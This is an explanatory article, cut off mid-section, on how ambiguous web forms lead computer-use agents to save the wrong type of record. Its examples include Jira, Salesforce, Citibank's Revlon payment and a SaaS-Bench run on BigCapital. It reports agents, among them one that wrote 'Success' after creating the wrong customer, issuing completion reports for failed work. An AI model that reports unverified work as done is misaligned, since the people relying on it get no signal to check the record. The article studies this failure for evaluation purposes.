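# Ambiguous web forms and silent failure in computer-use agents

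## Web forms, computer-use agents and silent failure

Computer-use agents are AI models that operate software through its ordinary interface, by clicking, typing and reading the screen or page. Those that work inside a browser are called web agents. Much of what people ask them to do is fill in forms, for example, to add a customer, enter an invoice or open a support ticket. Each of these tasks creates a record, a single item stored in the application's database, and the person who gave the task usually cares far more about the record than about the form.

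A web form can confirm a save even when the agent has created the wrong kind of record, as in this invented example. A bookkeeper asks an agent to add a company, Northgate Tools, as a customer, and mentions that the contact there is Maria Keller. The agent opens the New Customer form, fills in the boxes for first name, last name, company and email, and clicks Save. The application displays "Saved", and the agent reports that it has added Northgate Tools. But this application files any customer with a personal name as a person. The database now has an individual customer called Maria Keller, with Northgate Tools as a detail in her entry, and no company customer. The bookkeeper may find out weeks later, when a search for the company's invoices returns nothing.

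*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on 23 working business applications, documents a real run in the accounting program BigCapital that was much like this one.

### From the form to the database

A web form is a set of controls, such as text boxes, dropdowns and buttons. The page's developer gives each control that contributes data a name, and most of these controls also have a value. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, the part of the HTML standard that governs forms, defines the value as the control's internal state, which may differ from what the user typed. For example, if someone types "three" into a field that expects digits, the control's value doesn't change. A text box that nobody touches keeps its default value.

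When the user clicks the submit button, the browser sends the server a list of name–value pairs gathered from the form's controls. In an example from the HTML standard, a user types "Hello" into the only text box of a comment form, and the browser sends `comment=Hello&comment.dir=ltr&mode=add`. The browser supplied the second value, the writing direction, and the button supplied the third, the "mode". For the invented customer form, the list might read `type=individual&first_name=Maria&last_name=Keller&company=Northgate+Tools`, where a script on the page added the first pair as soon as the name boxes held text. The agent never typed "individual", and the word may never have appeared on the screen.

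After the click, the browser and then the server check the data before the server writes them to the database. According to web.dev's course for web developers, the browser can block submission until the values meet the form's criteria. MDN's *Using HTML form validation and the Constraint Validation API* lists possible criteria: a required field has a value, an email address has the right syntax, a number falls between a minimum and a maximum, and a text is not too long and matches a pattern. The server has to repeat the checks because a request can arrive without passing through the form's own; anyone can alter the page with the browser's developer tools or write the request by hand. As the IEEE Computer Society describes, the server then writes the data to the database if they pass, or returns them with an error message if they fail. After a successful write, the page typically shows a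 short confirmation, such as "Saved" in the example.

These checks work well against malformed input but are much less effective against a well-formed record of the wrong kind. For example, a sample script from MDN requires the postal code to match the format of the selected country, which is four digits for Switzerland and five for France or Germany. A user who enters the Paris code 75012 gets an error if Switzerland is selected but not if Germany is, because French and German codes have the same format.

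A stricter script, with a list of every real German code, could catch that slip, but no such list would help the bookkeeper. Maria Keller is an acceptable individual customer, and many businesses have thousands like her, so an application that refused the record would be broken. The record is wrong only because it doesn't match the bookkeeper's request, which is in the agent's instructions and never reaches the server. The green "Saved" is accurate only in the sense that the server stored a record.

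### The agent's loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot click anything itself. A program called a harness gives the model a description of the page and carries out the model's chosen actions in the browser. Shi and colleagues used a harness named browser-use for every model they tested, and their setup is reasonably representative of how such agents work.

At each step, the harness gives the model a screenshot of the visible part of the page along with the page's DOM, the tree of elements the browser builds to draw the page. The model then writes a short piece of reasoning in which it evaluates the last step, records what it has done so far, and sets a next goal. It picks an action from a fixed list that includes navigating, clicking, typing and scrolling. The harness performs the action, the page changes or fails to change, and the cycle repeats. Most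 of Claude Opus 4.6's actions in these tests were clicks, key presses and text entry. Runs averaged between 140 and 324 steps, depending on the model.

One action on the list is "done". The agent chooses it to end the run and give a completion report, which is a statement that the task is finished, usually with a summary of what the agent did.

During a run, the agent gets no feedback on whether its evaluations are correct. In Shi and colleagues' tests, it had the task description, the addresses of the applications and a login, but no access to the databases or to the program that would later score the run. Like a clerk at a screen, it could learn what the application had stored only from the page.

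A run can also end without a completion report. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a run stopped when the agent declared it finished, when the agent used up its 40 actions or its time, or when the harness hit an error it could not recover from. The researchers then scored the data on the server, whether or not the agent had declared the run finished.

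### Four ways a run can end

That scoring rule separates whether the saved state is right from whether the agent reported completion. The saved state is what the application has stored after the agent's actions, not what the page shows or the agent reports. It is right if it contains every change the task called for and the agent changed nothing it should have left alone. Together, the two distinctions give four outcomes, shown here with counts for an invented set of 100 runs of the bookkeeper's task.

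| | Agent reports completion | Agent does not report completion |
|---|---|---|
| **Saved state right** | Success: 60 runs | Unreported success: 4 runs |
| **Saved state wrong** | False completion: 24 runs | Open failure: 12 runs |

An open failure wastes time, but the bookkeeper knows to step in. After an unreported success, someone may repeat the task and create a duplicate. After a false completion, the bookkeeper has a report of success and no particular reason to check it.

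A silent failure is a false completion in which no error appeared. Suppose that in 4 of the 24 false completions, the page displayed a red message and the agent reported success anyway. Those 4 are reading failures, which a person watching the screen would have caught. The other 20 are silent failures, making up 20% of all runs.

The false-completion rate is the share of runs reported as finished in which the task failed. Here it is 24 / (60 + 24), or about 29%. This rate is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust a completion report. The 20% figure is closer to what an auditor would want, because it gives the expected number of unnoticed failures per hundred tasks.

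The number of silent failures can fall while the false-completion rate stays the same. If the agent withheld half of its reports, from right and wrong runs alike, 30 right runs and 12 wrong ones would end with a report. Silent failures would fall from 20 to 10, but the false-completion rate would be 12/42, still 29%. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which agents that reported completion less often were no more reliable when they did. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended only about 65% of their runs with a completion report, against 99–100% for four others, yet 55% and 58% of the runs they declared finished had failed. Among the agents that nearly always reported completion, the lowest rate was 54%.

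The rate ranged from 54% to 85% across the six agents that read the page as text. These are not error rates for ordinary use, because Yin and colleagues deliberately added obstacles to the websites, such as misleading "Saved" messages and temporary server errors. A competent user could detect and work around each one. The figures also count every run that ended with the completion action, even if the agent did not claim success in its closing message. Newer versions of the models now exist.

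Yin and colleagues call their measure the false-positive rate, but it is the false-completion rate as defined above, with declared runs as the denominator. In statistics, the false-positive rate is normally the share of all failed cases that a test wrongly passes. For the invented runs, that would be 24 out of 36, or 67%.

Some web agents have always stopped too early. *WebCanvas* (2024), an evaluation of web agents on live websites, described one that was asked to track a customer's rebate with the retailer Menards. It reached the "Track Your Rebate" page and ended the run without completing the form. In other runs, the agent formed the right plan but didn't carry it out, then mistook its earlier note of the plan for proof that it had acted. A glance at the website would expose these errors, because nothing was entered. The bookkeeper's case is harder to spot because a record exists with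 the right names in it, and even a person might skim past it.

### The gulf of evaluation and mode errors

People have long had the same trouble with machines, and the psychologist Donald Norman gave the standard account of it in *Cognitive Engineering* (1986). He began with the difference between a person's goals, which are psychological, such as "have this company on the books", and the machine's state, which is presented in physical terms, such as text on a display. The person has to work out which action will achieve the goal, which Norman called crossing the gulf of execution, and then judge from the display whether the goal has been met, which he called crossing the gulf of evaluation. He credited the image of a gulf to his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins.

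The return crossing has four segments: the interface displays something, the user perceives it, the user interprets it, and the user compares the interpretation with the original goal. In the bookkeeper's case, the interface displays "Saved" and the agent reads it correctly. But the agent misinterprets the message, which means only that a record was stored, as confirmation that the company was stored. That mistaken interpretation matches the goal, so the comparison reveals no error.

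Norman's refrigerator had two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", and each looked as if it set the temperature of its own compartment. In use the two interacted. Norman suspected that the machine had a single thermostat and that the other control only divided the cold air. Owners would have found this almost impossible to learn by trial, because the instructions told them to wait 24 hours for the temperature to settle. The clear labels were part of the problem. Norman argued that users build a mental model of a system from the "system image", which is the visible device plus its documentation, and have no access to the designer's model. The customer form also has clear labels, such as "First name" and "Company", but its system image doesn't include the rule that turns one combination of them into a person.

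*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) describes a kind of human error that closely fits ambiguous web forms. A mode is a state of a system in which an action has a different effect than it has in another state. Norman explained that the term "mode error" came from text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a person who typed the word "edit" as text while the system was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript, and then the ability to undo the damage. Norman concluded that in such cases the person has a sound intention and carries out the action properly, but has misjudged the situation.

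The customer form has modes in this sense. Typing "Northgate Tools" into the company box creates a company customer if the name boxes are empty, but adds a detail to a person's record if they are filled in.

The fit is imperfect, though, because people who used those editors generally knew that both modes existed and lost track of which one they were in. An agent filling in the customer form may have seen nothing to suggest that the form has two modes, even though its own entries switched the form from one to the other a moment earlier. The agent's mistake is closer to a wrong model of the application than to a momentary slip, and paying more attention to the screen would not fix it.

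Norman also asked why people fail to notice some of their errors, and this part of his account applies more easily to agents. In his example, a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the wing mirror said "window" instead. The driver repeated the request several times to the baffled passenger and never heard the mistake. Norman explained that whatever monitored the driver's speech was checking whether the word came out properly, and "window" did. To catch an error, a person has to compare the intention and the act at the same level of description. In the 1986 chapter, Norman called this the problem of level and said that the usual displays do nothing to help with it. An agent that checks whether its click registered and whether a confirmation appeared is checking at the level of clicks, but the bookkeeper's request was about what kind of customer the books should contain.

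Norman could not say how often people make such errors. He had examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, but declined to give percentages because observers are selective in what they write down. Researchers who test agents on software they host themselves can measure error rates more easily because they can check the database after every run.

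## How a form control decides what kind of record is saved

The bookkeeper's application files any customer with a personal name as a person. That rule is a small function, which takes the values in the form and returns a record of one kind or the other. Developers often keep both kinds in a single table and tell them apart with one column, known as the discriminator. For the invented application, leaving out first names, the table might look like this:

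```
customers
  id          number
  type        "company" or "individual"
  last_name   text, can be empty
  company     text, can be empty
  email       text
```

The `type` column holds the record's entity type, the kind of thing the record represents. The page's script sets it by checking only whether the last-name box contains text. Two submissions that differ in a single box therefore produce different kinds of customer:

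| | Submission A | Submission B |
|---|---|---|
| **Last name** | (empty) | Keller |
| **Company** | Northgate Tools | Northgate Tools |
| **Email** | maria@northgate.example | maria@northgate.example |
| **Saved type** | company | individual |

The last-name box is a type-setting control, a form element whose value decides the entity type, either openly or by implication. This box does so by implication, because nothing in the label "Last name" suggests that the value affects the entity type.

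The labels would also fit a different rule, in which any text in the company box makes the customer a company:

| Boxes filled | If a personal name makes a person | If a company name makes a company |
|---|---|---|
| **Last name only** | individual | individual |
| **Company only** | company | company |
| **Both** | individual | company |

A form is ambiguous when its visible labels and messages are consistent with more than one rule for what it will save. Someone could enter fifty private customers and fifty companies without learning which of these two rules the application follows. The rules give different results only for a customer with both a personal name and a company name, which is the kind of record the bookkeeper asked for.

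Real applications use both controls that set the record type openly and controls that set it by implication. In many applications, the record type also depends on inputs that are not on the form, such as an administrator's settings or the user's previous entry.

### Dropdowns that start with an answer

Jira, Atlassian's program for tracking work in projects, has a dropdown for the type of each item, such as bug, task or story. (Atlassian is renaming "issues" to "work items", so its documentation uses both terms.) An administrator chooses the available types, their order and the default, as Atlassian's *What are work type schemes?* explains. The dropdown starts with a type already selected, so a user who wants that type can leave it unchanged.

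The preselected type is often not the administrator's default. In *"Default issue type" setting is not working*, Khalashe (2022) reported that the form kept offering the last type used, even after the default was set to "bug". A reply quoted Atlassian's order of precedence: the type used most recently in the session, then the configured default, then the first type in the list. If the default is set to "None", the form shows the first type in the list instead of a blank, according to Atlassian's *The default issue type is not taken into account*.

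Suppose an agent has to file ten bugs and then one task. If it doesn't change the dropdown on the eleventh form, it files an eleventh bug. The same clicks and typing might have created a task in a fresh session.

Atlassian's pages give conflicting accounts of how long this memory lasts. According to *How to change the default issue type*, the last type used overrides the default configured in any project, but according to the page on the ignored default, the memory resets when the user changes projects or logs off. *Default Issue type feature is not working*, an Atlassian bug report, describes projects where the administrator had set the default to "Epic" but the form always displayed "Task". An agent that had read the project's settings would reasonably have expected the wrong type. The dropdown on the open form is a better guide to the selected type than any of this documentation.

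Still, an explicit dropdown is the easiest control for setting the type correctly, because the type is visible before the save and on the item's own page afterwards. Changing it later can be harder. In Jira Data Center, the version that organisations host themselves, a user can edit the type only if the old and new types share a field configuration and a workflow (the set of statuses an item passes through). Otherwise, the user has to use a separate procedure called Move, as Atlassian's *Unable to set Issue Type when creating/editing issues in Jira server* explains.

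Some business software shows the type of customer just as explicitly. Frappe documents a Customer Type field in its ERPNext software that distinguishes companies, individuals and partnerships, and notes that the choice can affect naming and reporting. Such a form would at least have shown the bookkeeper's agent the word "Individual" or "Company".

An administrator or user can also hide an explicit control. Salesforce, a widely used program for managing customer relationships, lets an organisation define several "record types" for one kind of record, and a page normally prompts the user to pick one. *Set a Default Record Type*, from the Salesforce-based product AdvologixPM, describes a personal setting that inserts the default automatically and skips that page. This saves a click for someone who creates the same type all day, but an agent working in that person's account would see only the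 form that follows, with no sign that there had been a choice.

### A type implied by which boxes are filled

Salesforce has a rule much like the second one in the table above. It stores companies as "business accounts" and individual consumers as "person accounts", and a field named Is Person Account distinguishes them. Sales staff often begin with a lead, the record of a possible customer, and convert it to an account later. According to Salesforce's *Setting Up Person Accounts* (2024), a lead with a value in the Company field becomes a business account, and a lead without one becomes a person account.

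Under Salesforce's rule, Maria Keller of Northgate Tools would become a business account, as the bookkeeper wanted. In the invented application, the same entries create a person record. An agent that had learned Salesforce's convention would confidently expect the wrong kind of record there.

Salesforce applies the rule in Lightning Experience, its newer interface. In the older interface and the mobile app, a user can instead attach a lead without a company to an existing business account.

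The rule depends only on whether the Company field is empty, so any text counts, even if it doesn't name a company. Jas (2017), in *Person Account vs Business Account*, described customers who had answered a question about their company with "NONE" or "N/A" and ended up as business accounts. A reply suggested that a workflow in the organisation's own Salesforce set-up was probably responsible. Whatever the cause, an emptiness test would produce the same pattern. A person reading the form would treat "N/A" and a blank box as the same answer, but such a test would assign them different account types. An agent that tends to fill in every box could therefore create the wrong type of record.

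Before the conversion, the user sees a Company box, which may be empty, and nothing that mentions the account type. Afterwards, the difference is visible but small. In Lightning Experience, a business account has a building icon, and a person account has an icon of a person with a building. An administrator can make the difference clearer by adding the Is Person Account field to lists and search results.

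Correcting the type takes work. Salesforce says there is "no easy way" to turn business accounts into person accounts. Users can change an account's record type within the business group or within the person group, but moving an account from one group to the other requires either using the API, the interface meant for other programs, or exporting the accounts to a spreadsheet, changing the data and importing it again. A business account can be converted only if it has exactly one contact and no parent account. The conversion deletes some of the original data, including the account's name and the contact's phone number, unless someone has first created custom fields to hold them. A company filed as a person would need the opposite conversion, which follows a similar procedure.

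The wrong type also limits what others can do with the record until someone corrects it. A person account cannot belong to an account hierarchy, so staff could not place Northgate Tools under its parent company. It also cannot have direct relationships with contacts, so a second contact at the firm could only have an indirect link to it. A colleague who runs into one of these limits months later may be the first to discover the mistake.

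### Options and fields that depend on other entries

Some forms have a dropdown whose options the program builds from what the user has typed in other fields. Accounting programs, which include BigCapital, often use one in customer forms for the display name, the name under which the customer appears in lists. On its help pages, Intuit advises QuickBooks Online users who find no suitable option to fill in the first-name and last-name fields and then reopen the dropdown. Zoho's *Why do I select a display name for my customers and vendors?* gives the same order of steps for Zoho Books: enter the names, choose the display name from the dropdown, then click Save.

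The order in which the user fills in the form therefore matters. Someone who opens the dropdown first sees few or no options and may conclude that it is empty or broken, while a user who never opens it accepts whatever the program picks. In *Creating a new customer defaults to contact name???*, Stillonthefence complained that QuickBooks Online picked the contact's name when the user wanted the business's, so the user had to go back and edit the customer. A QuickBooks employee replied in January 2021 that this was "working as designed".

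In QuickBooks and Zoho Books, the dropdown sets a display name, and their help pages don't describe it as choosing between a company and a person. The user can see the name before saving and in the customer list afterwards, and can change it by editing the customer. A wrong name is a much milder problem than a wrong entity type, but the two can look identical in a list, so the visible name is weak evidence of the type. An entry that reads "Maria Keller" might be an individual customer or a company listed under its contact's name. Someone skimming the list could also mistake an individual customer whose display name is "Northgate Tools" for a company.

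Other forms change their fields according to the record type. In Salesforce's older interface, the fields in a short form on the accounts page depend on whether the default record type is a person account or a business account. For leads, Salesforce tells administrators to build two layouts, one with the Company field for leads that will become business accounts and one without it for leads that will become person accounts. A user of the second layout cannot enter a company, so the choice of layout has already determined the account type.

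Before saving, the only sign that the form will create a person is the missing company box. The form looks complete without it, so anyone who has never seen the other version could easily miss this. An agent trying to enter a company might well type "Northgate Tools" into the last-name box, which would accept it. This would create a person with the surname Northgate Tools, and the customer list would still show the expected name. The saved record's page would be of little help, because person accounts also have their own page layouts, which need not show what is missing. The record's type would be as hard to change as after any other wrong conversion.

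Jira administrators can also hide a field for one type and show it for another. An item could therefore lack fields that its new type uses, which is one reason Jira sometimes doesn't allow a simple edit of the type.

### The click that commits the choice

With some controls, selecting a value has no effect on the saved data until the user clicks another button. In Jira, for example, moving a work item can require choosing a new type, a new status, and values for required fields, depending on the destination. According to Atlassian's *Move a work item*, the user then reviews the changes and selects Move. A similar wizard, described in Atlassian's *Add, edit, and delete a work type scheme*, appears when an administrator removes a type that existing items still use. It ends with a summary of the changes and a Confirm button. An agent that stops at the summary leaves every item with its old type,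 even though the new one is on the screen.

The extra step is useful because it gives the user a last chance to see the consequences. When Murphy (2025) changed Jira items from "bug" to "incident" with the bulk Move procedure, a message warned that three fields would lose their contents. No warning appeared when Murphy made the same change one item at a time by clicking the type icon. The contents were at risk because an administrator had limited those fields to certain item types, and "incident" was not among them.

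Software that changes an item's type on a user's behalf can skip required fields. Atlassian's *Changing issue types using Rovo 'update work items' skill skips required field* reports that Rovo, the company's AI assistant, will turn a Jira story into a bug on request even when bugs have a required field that the story lacks. Jira's ordinary interface would ask for the value, but Rovo leaves the field empty. The suggested workaround is to move the item by hand. Atlassian's *Workflow transition stuck* describes a related bug in which changing the type through the API or an automation rule skips validation and can leave the item stuck in a status that the new type's workflow doesn't support. Correcting a wrong type can therefore create another error that is no easier to notice.

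### Three boxes at Citibank

People make this kind of mistake too, and the courts have examined one very expensive case in detail. In *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, describes the events of 11 August 2020 largely in the trial judge's words.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. That day, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a newer one, and Revlon had decided to pay all the lenders the interest due so far. It was not repaying the principal, which was not due for another three years.

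Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no convenient way to record this. The easiest way, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. The interest would go to the lenders, and the staff would direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account" inside the bank. Because most Flexcube transactions were payments to outsiders, the software sent any payment out by wire unless someone overrode that default.

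The override had three boxes, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, each with a field for an account number. Citibank's manual told staff to set all three to the wash account. The employee who entered the transaction set only PRINCIPAL. That employee, the second employee who checked the entry and the senior manager who approved it all believed this was enough. They had some reason to, because in the screenshot discussed in Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, the user has plainly directed "PRINCIPAL" to an internal account and told the system to overwrite the default instruction.

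Three boxes allow eight combinations. Only one keeps the principal in the bank under the manual's rule, but all four with PRINCIPAL set do under the staff's rule. The two rules give different results for three combinations, and the staff had entered one of those. As with the customer form, the controls could be read in two ways, and the mistaken reading was the more natural one given the label.

Before the final step, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to confirm. The warning didn't include the amount or distinguish interest from principal. Because the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning would have been equally true of a correct transaction, and the employee clicked "YES". Shortly after 6 p.m. he emailed the team to confirm that the principal had gone to the wash account and the interest to the investors, which in the terms used for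 agents was a false completion report.

The error was already visible in screenshots taken that evening, which listed both $7.8 million in interest and $894 million in principal under "Amount Paid". The employee who sent them saw nothing wrong because he thought the $894 million was the payment into the wash account.

The next morning, a routine comparison of the previous day's debits and credits exposed the discrepancy. The staff first blamed the software, and the manager who had approved the payment sent his team an email with the subject line "Urgent Wash Account Does not Work". Later that day he learned that Flexcube had followed its rule and that nobody had set the other two boxes.

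Citibank asked the lenders to return the principal. Some of their managers sent back about $385 million, but ten refused to return roughly $500 million. Those ten had a strong motive to keep the money because Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. In 2021 the trial court let them keep it, under a New York rule that sometimes protects creditors who are mistakenly paid money they are owed. In September 2022 the Second Circuit vacated that judgment and sent the case back. It held that the rule did not apply, because the managers had notice of the mistake and the lenders were not yet entitled to repayment.

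Like the bookkeeper's agent, the Citibank staff entered what they meant to enter but misunderstood what the form would do with it. The most worrying part of the case is that all three reviewers shared the same false belief about the boxes, so a review process that could have caught a typing error did not catch this mistake.

The comparison has limits. At Citibank the boxes determined where money went, while the bookkeeper's form determined what type of customer a record described. Citibank's staff also had a manual with the correct rule, but the bookkeeper's agent had only the page. A bank compares its debits with its credits every day, so $894 million in the wrong place could not stay hidden for long. Filing a company as a person leaves the books balanced, so that kind of check would never find the error.

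## A worked case: the BigCapital customer form in SaaS-Bench

For the BigCapital accounting run, Shi and colleagues published the agent's notes from the steps where it went wrong, along with the scoring program's output. Readers can therefore trace one bad record from the form to the final score and test the researchers' explanation of it.

### The benchmark and its scores

SaaS stands for "software as a service", programs that people use over the internet, usually in a browser. SaaS-Bench has 106 tasks in 23 such programs across six areas of work, including business operations, healthcare and agriculture. The researchers host the programs themselves and reset them to the same starting data before every task. The agent works only through the browser and cannot run its own scripts on the page.

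Each task has a list of checkpoints, each worth a number of points. A checkpoint is a condition on the saved state, such as "this customer exists". After the run, a program called the verifier tests every checkpoint to decide whether the agent achieved the task. The checkpoint score is the share of points earned. A task counts towards the resolved score only if every checkpoint passes.

Only 45% of the candidate tasks passed the researchers' review. Experts also did the tasks by hand to check whether a person could finish them in the interface and whether the verifier scored the result correctly. Impossible tasks are therefore unlikely to explain much of what follows.

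In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best checkpoint score, 43.9%, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 less than a point behind. The best resolved score was 3.8%, or four of 106 tasks. Scores were lower on longer tasks, averaging 65% on tasks with six checkpoints or fewer and 27% on tasks with 18 or more.

Those scores are now old. In July, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reported a best result of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, counting only tasks completed in full. By the end of August, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) had reported 73% for Simular's agent Sai and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The August figures may include partial credit, in which case the real gain was smaller than it looks.

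Agents have little room left to improve on simpler browser work. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. These models would very likely beat the May scores on SaaS-Bench by a wide margin. But a slide deck has no customer type field that an agent could fill in wrongly. Artificial Analysis also found that the agents lost their few points mostly by misreading the page, and that they usually reported the work as done anyway. The 98% score is therefore weak evidence that a current model would get past BigCapital's customer form.

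### The task and the form

Bigcapital describes its program as open-source accounting and inventory software that small and medium businesses can host on their own servers. It is one of three programs in task bof_032. The client is a company called Arcturus Digital, whose contact is Elena Vasquez.

The agent starts in Twenty, a program for tracking customers and deals, where it must create records for the company and the deal. In BigCapital, it must create a company customer, two invoices for two project milestones, a payment and a journal entry. Finally, it sets up a celebration of the client's milestone in Pretix, a program for event tickets. The task has 18 checkpoints worth 33 points.

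Claude Opus 4.6 reached BigCapital's New Customer form at step 246 of 398. By then it had stored Arcturus Digital as a company and Elena Vasquez as a person in Twenty, and the verifier later accepted both records. So the agent had already distinguished the client from the contact.

According to Shi and colleagues, the agent entered Elena as the first name, Vasquez as the last name and Arcturus Digital as the company. It then spent twelve steps struggling with the dropdown for the required display name.

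At step 258 the agent had the dropdown open and found two options, "Elena Vasquez" and "Elena, Vasquez". It also noted that the company box appeared to be empty, although the researchers state that the agent had filled it in. The page may have lost the text during the twelve steps, or the agent may have misread the screen.

An empty company box would explain the missing option. If BigCapital builds the list of display names from the other boxes, as QuickBooks does, the list could include only a person's name until the company box was filled in. The agent planned to pick "Elena Vasquez", then type the company name, then save. If it had typed the company name first and reopened the dropdown, "Arcturus Digital" might well have been on the list.

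The agent's note at step 259 begins "Successfully created customer 'Arcturus Digital'" and ends with "Success". But BigCapital had saved a customer named Elena Vasquez, with Arcturus Digital as a detail in her entry.

The compulsory dropdown may have made things worse. It ensures that every customer has a display name, but an agent can get past it by choosing any option on the list, and here both options were wrong.

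Shi and colleagues say that a user who wants a company customer should enter only the company name and select it as the display name. This leaves the boxes for a person's name empty, even though the task mentions Elena Vasquez. They accept that entering both her name and the company's was reasonable.

### The records that followed

The agent then created two service items, an account for deferred revenue, two invoices, a payment and a journal entry. The items and the account, which didn't need a customer, later passed the verifier's checks. The invoices and the payment had to be attached to a customer, and the agent used Elena Vasquez.

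At step 311 the agent opened the Customer Balance Summary, a report of what each customer owes. The agent's notes list "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with a balance of $55,000. That was the balance the task called for, with the first milestone paid and the second outstanding. The agent wrote "BigCapital ALL DONE" and moved on to Pretix.

The amount was right, and the business's total of unpaid invoices presumably was too. Only the debtor's name was wrong. The wrong name came first on the line, followed in brackets by the name the agent was looking for.

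The verifier looked for a customer named Arcturus Digital and found none. It then looked for that customer's invoices, payment and balance. The dependency looks like this:

```
Customer "Arcturus Digital"            check 7        1 point
 |
 +-- Invoices and payment              checks 10-12   6 points
 |
 +-- Balance of $55,000                check 14       3 points
```

The balance also depends on the invoices and the payment, so an agent with the right customer could still fail check 14 because of a wrong invoice. If the customer is wrong, all five checks fail regardless of the invoices. The verifier reported a balance of zero instead of the expected $55,000 because it found no matching customer.

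The customer check is worth 1 point of 33, or 3% of the task. The four checks below it are worth 9, so the mistake cost up to 10 points, or 30%. It was a large loss but not the only one:

| Part of the task | Points |
|---|---|
| **Earned** | 8 |
| **Lost on the customer record itself** | 1 |
| **Lost on its invoices, payment and balance** | 9 |
| **Lost in Twenty** | 6 |
| **Lost on the five remaining checks** | 9 |
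| **Total** | 33 |

In Twenty, the agent left the deal marked as new instead of won, and the verifier found neither of two follow-up tasks. Shi and colleagues don't itemise the last five checks, which probably cover the journal entry and the Pretix event. None of the eight points earned came from these five checks.

With the right customer, the run could have scored at most 18 of 33, or 55%, and would still not have resolved the task. The wrong customer accounts for at most ten of the lost points, because an invoice can also be wrong for other reasons. The balance check is the one the agent would most plausibly have passed, since it had read the expected figure from the report.

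### Nine models on the same form

Shi and colleagues write that six of nine models failed to create Arcturus Digital as a company customer. That is correct, but it combines two quite different results. Their table of how far each model got separates them:

| Customer in BigCapital | Models, with points out of 33 |
|---|---|
| **Company customer** | Qwen 3.6 Plus (10), GPT-5.4 (7), Gemini 3.1 Pro (6) |
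| **Wrong kind of customer** | Claude Opus 4.6 (8), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (5), DeepSeek V4 Pro (5) |
| **No customer reported** | Kimi K2.5 (3), Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro (2), MiniMax M2.7 (0) |

We can't learn anything about the form from the last three models. Kimi K2.5 created the service items but no customer, Doubao's furthest recorded progress was a person in Twenty, and MiniMax passed no checks. Three of the six models that saved a customer got it wrong.

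Six models are too small a sample to estimate a rate from a result of three out of six. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%, and calculating even that requires treating the six models as interchangeable. Results also vary a great deal between runs of the same model. On a different task, about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points in three attempts from identical starting data. A second attempt at the customer form could easily have put a model in a different row of the table.

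The table also shows that three agents created the right customer through the same form. This weakens a stronger claim by Shi and colleagues, that handling such forms takes an explicit model of how an application's records correspond to ideas like "client", and that current agents lack this ability. The three agents may have understood the form, or they may have filled in the boxes in a luckier order, but readers can't tell which from the final scores.

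Having the right customer did not guarantee a better total score either. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher with the wrong customer than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the right one. GPT-5.4 put wrong details on its invoices, and none of the three models satisfied all the financial checks. The customer form was one of many difficulties for these models. A wrong customer would stand out far more if an agent got everything else right.

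### A wrong type or a wrong name

Shi and colleagues call the mistake a "silent entity-type misclassification". They say BigCapital uses the display-name dropdown to distinguish companies from individuals, so an agent that picks a person's name creates an individual customer.

The printed evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the display name was wrong. The verifier searched for the name Arcturus Digital and reported "not found", without printing a customer type. If BigCapital stores the type in a separate field, the agent could have saved a company customer listed under its contact's name, and the search would have failed in the same way.

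Other business programs differ on this point. According to Workshop Software's *How Customer Defaults and Validation Works*, the customer type determines the display name. A company appears under its company name and an individual under first and last name, so an entry that reads "Elena Vasquez" would almost certainly be an individual. Zoho Books has a separate setting for the default customer type. Zoho notes that customers who arrive through its online-shop product become business contacts by default, and it suggests that sellers who want individuals change the setting. A private shopper called Elena Vasquez could therefore be on file as a business.

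The hosting company Elestio's guide to BigCapital says that adding a customer involves a name, email, phone number, address "etc." It doesn't mention a type or display name, but because the list is open-ended, the omission is weak evidence that the form lacks them.

These are the possibilities, assuming that the verifier searched by display name alone:

| Display name | Type | Search for "Arcturus Digital" |
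|---|---|---|
| **Elena Vasquez** | individual (the researchers' account) | finds nothing |
| **Elena Vasquez** | company | finds nothing |
| **Arcturus Digital** | individual | finds a customer |
| **Arcturus Digital** | company (what the task asked for) | finds a customer |

The search distinguishes the right name from the wrong one but does not check the type. The agent certainly saved the wrong name. The researchers' interpretation is that it also saved the wrong type, which is plausible because they ran the program and had access to its database. However, they did not publish the type stored in the Elena Vasquez record, which would settle the matter.

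The answer affects how serious the mistake was, since a display name is usually much easier to correct than a type. If BigCapital links invoices to the customer record itself, as Shi and colleagues indicate, editing the name would probably also have brought the invoices, payment and balance back under Arcturus Digital.

It would also affect how fair the scoring was. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) says that a checker should test exactly what the task states, and reports that 16 of 150 audited failures were the checker's mistake. If the record was a company customer, failing it over the display name was strict but not unreasonable, because a colleague who searched the customer list for Arcturus Digital would have had the same trouble.

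The form was ambiguous on either reading, because the agent couldn't tell from its labels that a contact's name entered in the name boxes could become the customer's name.

### The chance of passing every check

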